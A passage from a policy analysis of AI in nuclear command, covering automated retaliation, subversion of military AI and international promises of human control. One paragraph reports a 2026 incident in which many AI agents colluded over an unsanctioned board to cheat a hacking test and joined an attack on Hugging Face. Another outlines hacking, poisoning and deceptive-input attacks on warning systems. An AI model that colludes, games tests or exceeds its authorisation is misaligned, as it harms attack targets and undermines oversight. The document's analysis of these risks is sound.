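Geist and Lohn's second explanation for Cold War restraint is that automatic retaliation was not a logical answer to the hardest strategic problems, such as compellence and crisis stability.

A machine that follows a fixed rule is bad at recognising a concession and holding fire in response. A machine with good judgement might manage both, but somebody would have to tell it how much of a concession was enough, and leaders often do not know that until they see the offer. Vaddi calls the use of nuclear weapons "inherently a political decision". A model might predict that an enemy will surrender once certain targets are gone, but the president has to judge whether that country's people would fight on and what his own voters would accept. More capable AI may get better at these predictions, but the president would still have to decide which outcome to prefer.

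Singer similarly argues that armed forces adopt AI to save money, time or staff, or to do something they are bad at, and he thinks nuclear war planning gives them few such reasons. In conventional war, he says, they have to find small targets in a changing environment, whereas nuclear weapons are for destroying large targets that stay in place. This is true of cities and air bases, but not of mobile missile launchers, which Vaddi says American strategy also aims to threaten. Singer's argument is also hard to reconcile with his warning that hypersonic weapons could leave leaders only a few minutes to decide, because AI is supposed to save time.

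These objections do not apply to using a machine to retaliate after a strike that kills the leader. By then compellence has failed, the crisis has become a war, and the leader has no authority left to guard. How much a machine would add depends on who else could give the order. A perfect machine would raise the chance of retaliation by only five percentage points if a successor or an officer would manage to give the order 95% of the time, but by 50 points if they would manage it half the time.

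McGuire evidently puts the United States near the first figure. It has planned extensively for an enemy decapitation strike, so he thinks removing people from the decision would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. O'Brien lists affordable ways to improve the odds further, such as restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft. A state with a single bunker, no trusted successor and enemy missiles close by would be nearer the second figure.

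Even people who firmly oppose automating a nuclear launch may be thinking only of the first launch. McGuire insists that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but says that "all bets are off" afterwards, when AI would probably make many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use. Vaddi imagines a president, perhaps 30 years from now, approving "option 1A" as a whole. Autonomous systems already in the region would then attack their targets without separate approval. A president who refuses to delegate the decision to start a nuclear war might therefore still let machines decide much of how it escalates.

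### Faults that better AI could reduce

Horowitz thinks the most important reason to doubt that armed forces will automate recklessly is that they want their weapons to work. They test systems before relying on them, and the difficulty of fully validating AI has been a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. Armed forces will become less cautious if AI improves enough to remove the faults that worry them.

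False alarms from faulty equipment are probably the easiest to reduce. Depp and Scharre (2024) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that AI often lacks the understanding of context that Petrov used. He noticed that the reported attack was suspiciously small and that ground radars had not picked it up. A current model could easily make both checks. But the next false alarm may be odd in a way that nobody has thought to look for, and it is harder to know whether a model would notice.

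The lack of data on nuclear war is harder to overcome. A general-purpose model needs fewer examples of a task than the narrow systems of 2018 did, and it might handle a nuclear crisis well. But no government could confirm this beforehand, so a cautious leader would have reason to refuse even a very capable machine.

Shanahan is cautious even though he expects AI to match or exceed people at more and more national security tasks. He worries that when many systems are connected, a small error in one may spread to others, and the combination may behave in ways that nobody designed. He also expects that enforcing limits on advanced AI agents will be far harder than directing them towards a task.

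An incident in July 2026 supports his concern. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the research groups METR and Redwood Research found about the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a hacking test, and about 700 joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the scoring worked. The test encouraged hacking, and the agents could reach a shared cache of files, neither of which would be true of a sensibly designed launch system. The investigators also found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The incident is a reason to doubt that a capable system will pursue its goal only in ways its designers intended, but it has no bearing on a simple rule that triggers when sensors detect explosions.

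### Faults that an enemy can keep alive

Once engineers have repaired a faulty sensor, it does not look for a new way to fail, but an enemy does. Geist and Lohn describe several ways to subvert a military AI:

- **Hacking.** An intruder could alter the data going in, the machine's output, or the picture between the output and the screen. Even a perfect analysis could then reach the president as a false one.
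- **Poisoned data.** An insider could replace some of the training data, or an enemy could plant misleading examples in public sources that developers use.
- **Deceptive inputs.** An enemy could move its forces in a particular pattern, or release particular statements in a particular order, to lead the machine to the wrong conclusion.

Better AI helps defenders with the first two, because it can search software for weaknesses and data for suspicious examples. Scharre and Depp mention cybersecurity as one part of American nuclear command where work on AI continues. Attackers will have AI too, so the advantage may not last.

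Deceptive inputs are a harder problem. Suppose only one scenario in a million would fool a warning system, which would be an excellent record in ordinary use. An enemy with a copy of the system, or a good imitation, could simulate three million scenarios and have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked. If the system were ten times more robust, the enemy would need only ten times as many trials. The enemy would still have to stage the scenario with real ships and missiles, and Geist and Lohn acknowledge that such deception may be more difficult in nuclear matters, where an outsider may not know all the inputs. Keeping the inputs secret would therefore give some protection.

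Conflict would also make the machine's data less reliable. O'Brien points out that a Go program always receives the exact position of the stones, whereas a rival state has every incentive to feed misleading data to a military system's sensors before a crisis. Once fighting starts, the satellites and radio links that supply the data become targets, even if nobody has used a nuclear weapon.

The designers of a dead hand face a dilemma. A machine that treats silence and lost sensors as signs of decapitation could come close to firing after a conventional attack on communications, while one that ignores them may miss a real decapitation strike. Requiring evidence of nuclear explosions, as Perimeter reportedly does, makes a mistaken launch less likely, but only while the explosion sensors are intact. Better AI could interpret the remaining data more sensibly, but the designers would still have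 to decide which error they feared more.

Depp and Scharre suggest a partial remedy. American warning practice already requires evidence from two kinds of sensor, and a similar rule could require agreement between two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. If a deception has an independent one in 100 chance of fooling each system, it fools both once in 10,000 attempts. But if a deception that fools one system also has a one in two chance of fooling the other, it fools both once in 200 attempts. Real systems may be closer to the second case, because developers learn from the same research and often use the same public data.

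### How trust could change

These faults restrain leaders only if leaders know about them. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, often after accidents, and eventually about as much as it deserves. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though faster-loading ones were already mature. An equally distrustful leader might reject a warning system that makes fewer mistakes than his officers, and an overconfident one might accept a system that makes more.

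Horowitz thinks slow progress in AI would keep armed forces wary, while fast progress might fix the faults before anyone deployed the system. The danger would be greatest if people were enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still had serious safety problems. AI in late 2026 fits this description, since the same kind of agent can do remarkable work and join an unauthorised attack. Horowitz also warns that an early accident with a military system could turn officials against the whole technology for a time. If it happened somewhere harmless, such an accident would restrain them more than any analyst's argument.

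### Blame, military habit and small steps

According to a 1970s IBM training document that O'Brien quotes, a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. In Senate testimony that Shanahan quotes, General Cotton likewise left accountability with humans. The principle may have some practical effect in peacetime, because an official who approved an automatic launcher could expect to answer for its failures. It has less effect if the failure is a nuclear war. Some leaders may also see an advantage in having a machine to blame.

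Senior officers have also shown some reluctance. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said the new B-21 bomber would carry a crew on nuclear missions, although it is designed to be able to fly without one. "I like the man in the loop," he explained. Depp and Scharre suspect that other senior officers agree, but note that his preference was not official policy.

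A state launches a missile only after deciding to attack, but it can send an uncrewed nuclear bomber on patrol before making that decision. While the bomber is in the air, the state has to rely on a radio link and the aircraft's software. In 2017 the US Army lost contact with a small drone, which flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver. Iran obtained an American stealth drone in 2011. Russia is still developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, so such risks don't deter every state.

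Familiarity could reduce distrust of machines. Horowitz cites a survey from about a decade ago in which soldiers who called for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities. Younger officers have grown up with algorithms, and he expects this to bring their trust in machines closer to the level that the machines' reliability warrants. That could make them more willing to rely on AI for warning and better at recognising when they should not.

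Public opinion may also discourage leaders from delegating. Singer believes that proposing to put AI in charge of nuclear weapons would end an elected leader's career, and reports that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". That figure does not settle how voters would react, because someone who often doubts a chatbot's answers could still accept a deterrent that the government called safe. Voters also could not protest against a system that the government kept secret.

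Officers, officials and voters are more likely to resist a dramatic change than a small one. In 2024 Depp and Scharre warned of "creeping automation", in which states take many small steps without clear limits. They asked whether a person who only delivers an algorithm's recommendation to the president would count as the human in the loop. The wording of a system's reports matters too. Software that detects a missile taking on fuel could report "fueling", which might lead an analyst to look for more information, or "preparing to launch", which is already a conclusion. Depp and Scharre thought it unrealistic to expect a person who has watched a machine work for hours to spot its one mistake and take over.

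They were firmer about dead hands, urging the United States to reject them explicitly and to respond to new threats by strengthening its second-strike forces.

In June 2026, the same two analysts reported modest progress towards getting nuclear states to accept human control. That progress and the Pentagon's low priority for nuclear AI make a sudden American decision to automate look less likely than their first article might have suggested. But they do less to address the analysts' worry about small steps towards automation, which can also happen outside the nuclear system.

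### The case for a limited role

People can support a strong nuclear arsenal and still oppose automating it. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that humans should never let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But he does want the Pentagon to use AI to predict how an adversary would react.

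In his example, the United States is at war with China and considers destroying a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. A model with profiles of Chinese leaders and data on both sides' forces might estimate a 68 per cent chance that China would attack American bases in Guam and Japan with conventional weapons, a 20 per cent chance that it would do nothing, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. A president would very much like to have such figures, but nobody could check them. Someone would have to observe roughly 120 such attacks to tell reliably whether the true chance of a nuclear response was 12 per cent or 6.

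Peters wants commanders to treat the model as one input among several. But he also writes that if AI predicts an adversary's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. Many people would also consider it irresponsible to overrule the better predictor, and a commander who did so and was wrong would have a lot to explain. Peters's argument for giving AI a limited role could therefore gradually lead commanders to rely on it more than he intends.

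ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, put a similar argument to Vaddi. Schneider said he would always choose a self-driving Waymo taxi over an average human driver, and he expects AI to do much intelligence and targeting work better than people within five or ten years. Vaddi thought that was probably right but did not accept that the argument applied to the launch decision, which he said should draw on the president's own experiences and feelings. His answer depends on leaders continuing to see nuclear use as a matter of values, because a leader who comes to see it as a forecasting problem has less reason to refuse to delegate it.

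Most of the restraints apply to the two degrees of delegation that have no human in the loop. They do little to stop a government from adopting software that recommends a response or leaves a person little time to approve one.

| Restraint | What it blocks on the scale of delegation | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' attachment to power | Machine judgement, and preset launch while the leader is alive | Fear of decapitation, or more distrust of officers than of machines |
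| Leaders' wish to keep their hands free | Preset launch above all | A system that leaders believe they can switch off in time |
| Few problems that automation solves | Preset launch and machine judgement, in states with secure forces and trusted successors | Exposed forces, no reliable successor, or a nuclear war that has already begun |
| False alarms and missing data | Preset launch and machine judgement | A long run of good results in peacetime, even if it proves little about war |
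| Subversion by an enemy | Machine judgement above all, and sometimes recommending | Overconfidence in secrecy or in a second AI system |
| Unexpected behaviour by capable AI | Machine judgement, but not fixed rules | Several years without a serious incident |
| Accountability and military habit | Preset launch, machine judgement and uncrewed nuclear bombers | Small steps, familiarity, or a leader who wants something to blame |
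| Public opposition | Open adoption of automated launch in democracies | Secrecy, or everyday reliance on AI |

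## What promises of human control can achieve

A government that does not want to automate nuclear launch gives up little by saying so publicly. By July 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. It lists no such statement by North Korea or Israel.

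### Who has promised what

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that states affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Britain published its own promise of human control in June 2022 and a joint one with the United States and France in August. Both came before the American promise of October 2022, which Vaddi told ChinaTalk was a first among the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers.

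The last column of the table gives each state's vote on a United Nations resolution of December 2025 that demanded human control.

| State | Clearest wording | Form | UN vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use (2022 and 2026) | Policy documents and a statement of policy in law | Against |
| Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" (2022) | National strategy and joint paper | Against |
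| France | "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022) | Joint paper, noted again in 2026 | Against |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" (2026, unofficial translation) | National report to an NPT conference | Against |
| China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024) | Matching accounts of a summit | Abstained |
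| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use | Written comment to the UN | Abstained |
| North Korea | None listed | None | Against |
| Israel | None listed | None | Against |

None of these promises is a treaty. The best known came from the November 2024 meeting of Presidents Biden and Xi, after which both governments included the same sentence in their accounts. The Americans had spent about two years trying to get that statement. Vaddi calls it a win but "wouldn't call it an agreement".

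Russia was the last of the five to make a promise specifically about nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) still counted only four in June 2025. Russia had earlier objected to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, for the convenient but accurate reason that international law does not define them.

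Pakistan urges "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse human control, but under the NPT that phrase covers only five states, and Pakistan is not one of them. Pakistan did, however, endorse a 2024 summit document that uses almost the same words as the American, British and French paper. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a promise about them. North Korea's 2022 law promises an automatic strike, which suggests a move away from human control.

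The Trump administration repeated the American promise in May 2026 but left out the words "all actions critical to", so a lawyer could argue that one person somewhere in the briefing process would satisfy it. Congress declared in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This is a statement of policy, and it covers carrying out the decision but not the advice behind it. Congress did not pass a 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have banned spending federal money on a launch without meaningful human control.

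### Why nuclear states voted against human control

The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, six nuclear-armed states voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

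Governments that had promised human control voted against a resolution demanding it. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports the objections. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan, which abstained, said the resolution ignored risks outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and differences in how states manage their systems and what they disclose.

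The resolution is not legally binding, so these governments were probably trying to avoid being expected to explain their command systems to everyone else. The text also covers much more than the decision to launch. Su and colleagues note that "NC3" in China refers mainly to software, while the American term covers a whole set of infrastructure, so the same sentence would apply to different things in different countries.

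The United States has become more hostile to international rules on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it supported a broad UN resolution in 2024 but opposed a similar one in November 2025, saying it risked leading to "a global governance regime". An American draft declaration on military AI in 2023 included human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version left it out.

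Treaty meetings have produced little more. The NPT review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear powers insisted on removing passages that would have committed them to disarmament negotiations. Yet Russia and the United States both included promises of human control in their national reports for the conference.

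*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a June meeting of governments in Geneva as the first UN gathering on military AI. Kimball calls the exchanges inconclusive. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026) reports that separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to hold more, after Russian opposition had weakened the outcome. Nuclear states seem willing to promise human control as long as they choose the wording and nobody else verifies their compliance.

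### What the promises permit

The next table applies three of the texts to the six degrees of delegation. The entries are interpretations, because the governments have not agreed on definitions.

| Degree | Biden and Xi: human control over the decision to use | United States: human in the loop for informing and executing | UN resolution: human control and oversight of NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Permitted | Permitted if a person takes part | Permitted with oversight |
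| Recommending | Permitted | Permitted if a person takes part | Permitted with oversight |
| Hurried approval | Permitted | Permitted, with no minimum time | Unclear |
| Pre-delegation | Permitted | Unclear, since the president does not order the particular launch | Permitted |
| Preset launch | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Machine judgement | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The Biden-Xi wording doesn't make clear whether preset launch is allowed, because a leader who switches on an automatic system could say that a human made the decision, only earlier. Russia's phrase "decisive role" allows the same argument. Russia could keep Perimeter as Yarynich described it without breaking its promise, since leaders activate the system and officers fire.

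Differing definitions of AI also leave a gap. RSIS uses the term for systems trained on large datasets and excludes pre-programmed rules, while the Federation of American Scientists' workshop counted rule-based programs as AI. Under RSIS's definition, a ban on "AI launch" would not cover Kahn's doomsday machine. A safer rule would forbid any launch without human approval and not mention AI.

All three texts are weakest on AI that advises leaders. Software could shape a president's choice, as it did in the alert about missile launchers, and the state would arguably still have kept every promise in the table if officers had helped prepare the briefing. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argued that existing initiatives did not adequately address the risks of decision support, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative makes a similar point about leaders who have to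 rely on AI to keep up.

American officials left some of this leeway on purpose. McGuire says that "no AI in NC3" misstates the policy, because AI has to be throughout the system and only the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. Kimball quotes the head of Strategic Command telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. He was describing data analysis, which is consistent with the American promise as long as people remain involved.

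### What outsiders could check

States can use satellites to count each other's missile silos, but not to inspect each other's software, which they have good reason to keep secret. A computer that waits for an officer's approval may differ by only a single setting from one that does not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that states may have no way to verify human control over each other's weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz think it would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify compliance with a ban on automated launch.

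Inspectors could confirm that a launch procedure includes a human, but they would struggle to rule out a second route to launch that bypasses the procedure. A foreign observer at a Soviet missile exercise in 1985 would have seen officers receiving and checking orders in the usual way. Perimeter was already on duty, but it stayed largely dormant in peacetime.

Force posture is easier to observe. If a state stores its warheads apart from its missiles, no software can launch a nuclear strike until people have put the two together. That takes time, and other states may notice the movement. Kimball wants nuclear states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation. Doing so would protect human control more than another promise about AI would, but it would also be a much larger concession.

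Exercises could test whether leaders have time to think. A government might promise that its procedures always leave at least ten minutes between the first full briefing and a launch order, then let observers time surprise drills, including some with false warnings. If 30 drills in a row met the minimum, observers could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one similar drill in ten would fall short. They would know less about a real crisis, and Shanahan calls exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient because no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system under attack.

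A minimum decision time would also force a state to change its plans. A missile from a nearby submarine can arrive before the rest of the launch procedure is finished, so a president could be sure of ten minutes to decide only if willing to decide after the first weapons had landed. States with exposed silos might therefore refuse to accept a minimum, and their rivals would learn something from the refusal about how those states plan to fight.

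Fail-safe reviews avoid the problem of foreign inspectors because each state examines its own forces. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of whether nuclear systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It wants every nuclear state to conduct new reviews that account for AI, since earlier ones could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The reviewers would need expertise in both frontier AI models and nuclear operations, because people who work in one field often do not understand the other.

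Such a review is one of the more realistic proposals because a government has its own reasons to want one. It would do less to reassure a rival, because a state could announce that its review had found no problems and nobody outside could tell whether the reviewers had been independent or had seen everything.

### Proposals for firmer rules

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in November, calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Kimball, who directs the association, had given examples in July:

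- AI that assists early warning should stay physically disconnected from launch authority.
- AI should not select targets for nuclear war plans, or choose new ones after a nuclear war has begun.
- Nuclear states should report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI they use in nuclear command and how they limit its risks.

Physical separation is the most useful of these for preventing automated launch. Engineers can confirm that no cable connects two systems more easily than they can check a program, and a state would need time to install one. Inspectors would still have to worry about hidden links, and separation would not stop an officer who believes a warning from passing it to the president. A ban on AI targeting addresses AI advice more directly, but a rival could hardly tell whether a planner had used a chatbot.

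Regular reporting looks unlikely soon. Resolution 80/23 only urged states to inform others voluntarily, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

Su and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, suggest that nuclear states start more modestly, by identifying which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising. States that could not agree on what human control means might still agree, for instance, that software should not both assess a warning and draft the response. SIPRI also proposes standards for safety and reliability testing, and achievable near-term goals for existing forums.

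Some rules would not need a treaty. The Federation of American Scientists, which had found no American guidance on AI in nuclear command, recommends comparing each AI proposal with simpler ways of getting the same benefit. If the aim is to give the president five more minutes to decide, a change in doctrine might do that with less risk than a new AI model.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is fairly hopeful about agreements. It answers the common criticism that AI changes too fast for diplomacy by arguing that armed forces absorb it slowly enough for an agreement made now to stay relevant for years. This argument is reasonable for launch systems, which states replace over decades, but less convincing for intelligence analysis, where an analyst can start using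 a new chatbot the day it comes out.

### Whether a promise reduces the pressure

The promises so far mostly reflect how little pressure governments feel to automate launch. McGuire recalls that the American promise got into the 2022 policy almost because the Defense Department had more pressing concerns. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* describes the Biden-Xi statement as "low-hanging fruit", since fully autonomous nuclear weapons were not very likely anyway. Perry World House likewise says that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow machine launch, though they have not formally committed to renouncing it.

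A promise could still reduce the pressure to automate if it made rivals less suspicious. Participants in the federation's workshop feared that states would assume an adversary had already connected its launchers to its warning sensors. In the earlier game between two rivals, a state lost 5 points by being slower than an automated enemy and gained 1 by being faster, and each automated system caused 2 points of harm through accidents. With those numbers, a state does better to automate if it believes there is more than a 25 per cent chance that its rival has done so.

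Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival has automated. A promise that the rival would make whether or not it had automated should not change this estimate. But suppose the rival also opens an exercise to observers, which it would do 90 per cent of the time if people were in control and 50 per cent of the time if it had automated. The estimate then falls to about 19 per cent, and the state no longer wants to automate. A promise is therefore most useful when it gives a state a reason to show others something they can check.

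Promises can also make automation more expensive. Schwartz and Horowitz want a binding agreement among more nuclear states, which each would also write into domestic law, because a formal public commitment raises the cost of breaking it. The sanctions they propose would raise it further. A leader then gains from automating only if

benefit > harm from accidents + chance of exposure × penalty.

If the harm from accidents is 2, the penalty is 4 and a secret system has a one in four chance of exposure, the system is worth adopting only if its benefit exceeds 3, compared with 2 if there were no penalty. A leader who wants to frighten an enemy with the machine has to reveal it, so he would certainly face the penalty, and the benefit would have to exceed 6. Promises and sanctions should therefore discourage a public automatic threat more than a secret system for retaliating after decapitation.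 They might also lead a state to keep its machine secret, which would remove the coercive advantage but not the danger of an accident.

Sanctions would probably have the least effect on the states that worry people most. Russia and North Korea are already under heavy sanctions, so new ones would add little. China has more to lose because it trades far more with the countries that might impose them. Russia and China can also veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, and any government that acted alone would have to convince others that its secret intelligence about a piece of software was right.

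A state that is losing a war is even harder to restrain. If its leaders expect to lose power or their lives in a defeat, the benefit of a last gamble might be 20 in the same example, and a penalty of 4 would not stop them. They might not even have to break a treaty, because they could legally withdraw from it. The NPT allows a member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and nuclear states would probably insist on a similar clause in any ban on automated launch.

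A promise of human control may do some good even if a government abandons it in a crisis. A government that kept the promise in peacetime would have no automatic launch system ready to switch on, and building one during a crisis would be hard. AI is making this easier, since coding agents could write much of the software in days. Connecting the software to sensors and launchers would take longer, especially if the government had agreed to keep them physically apart.
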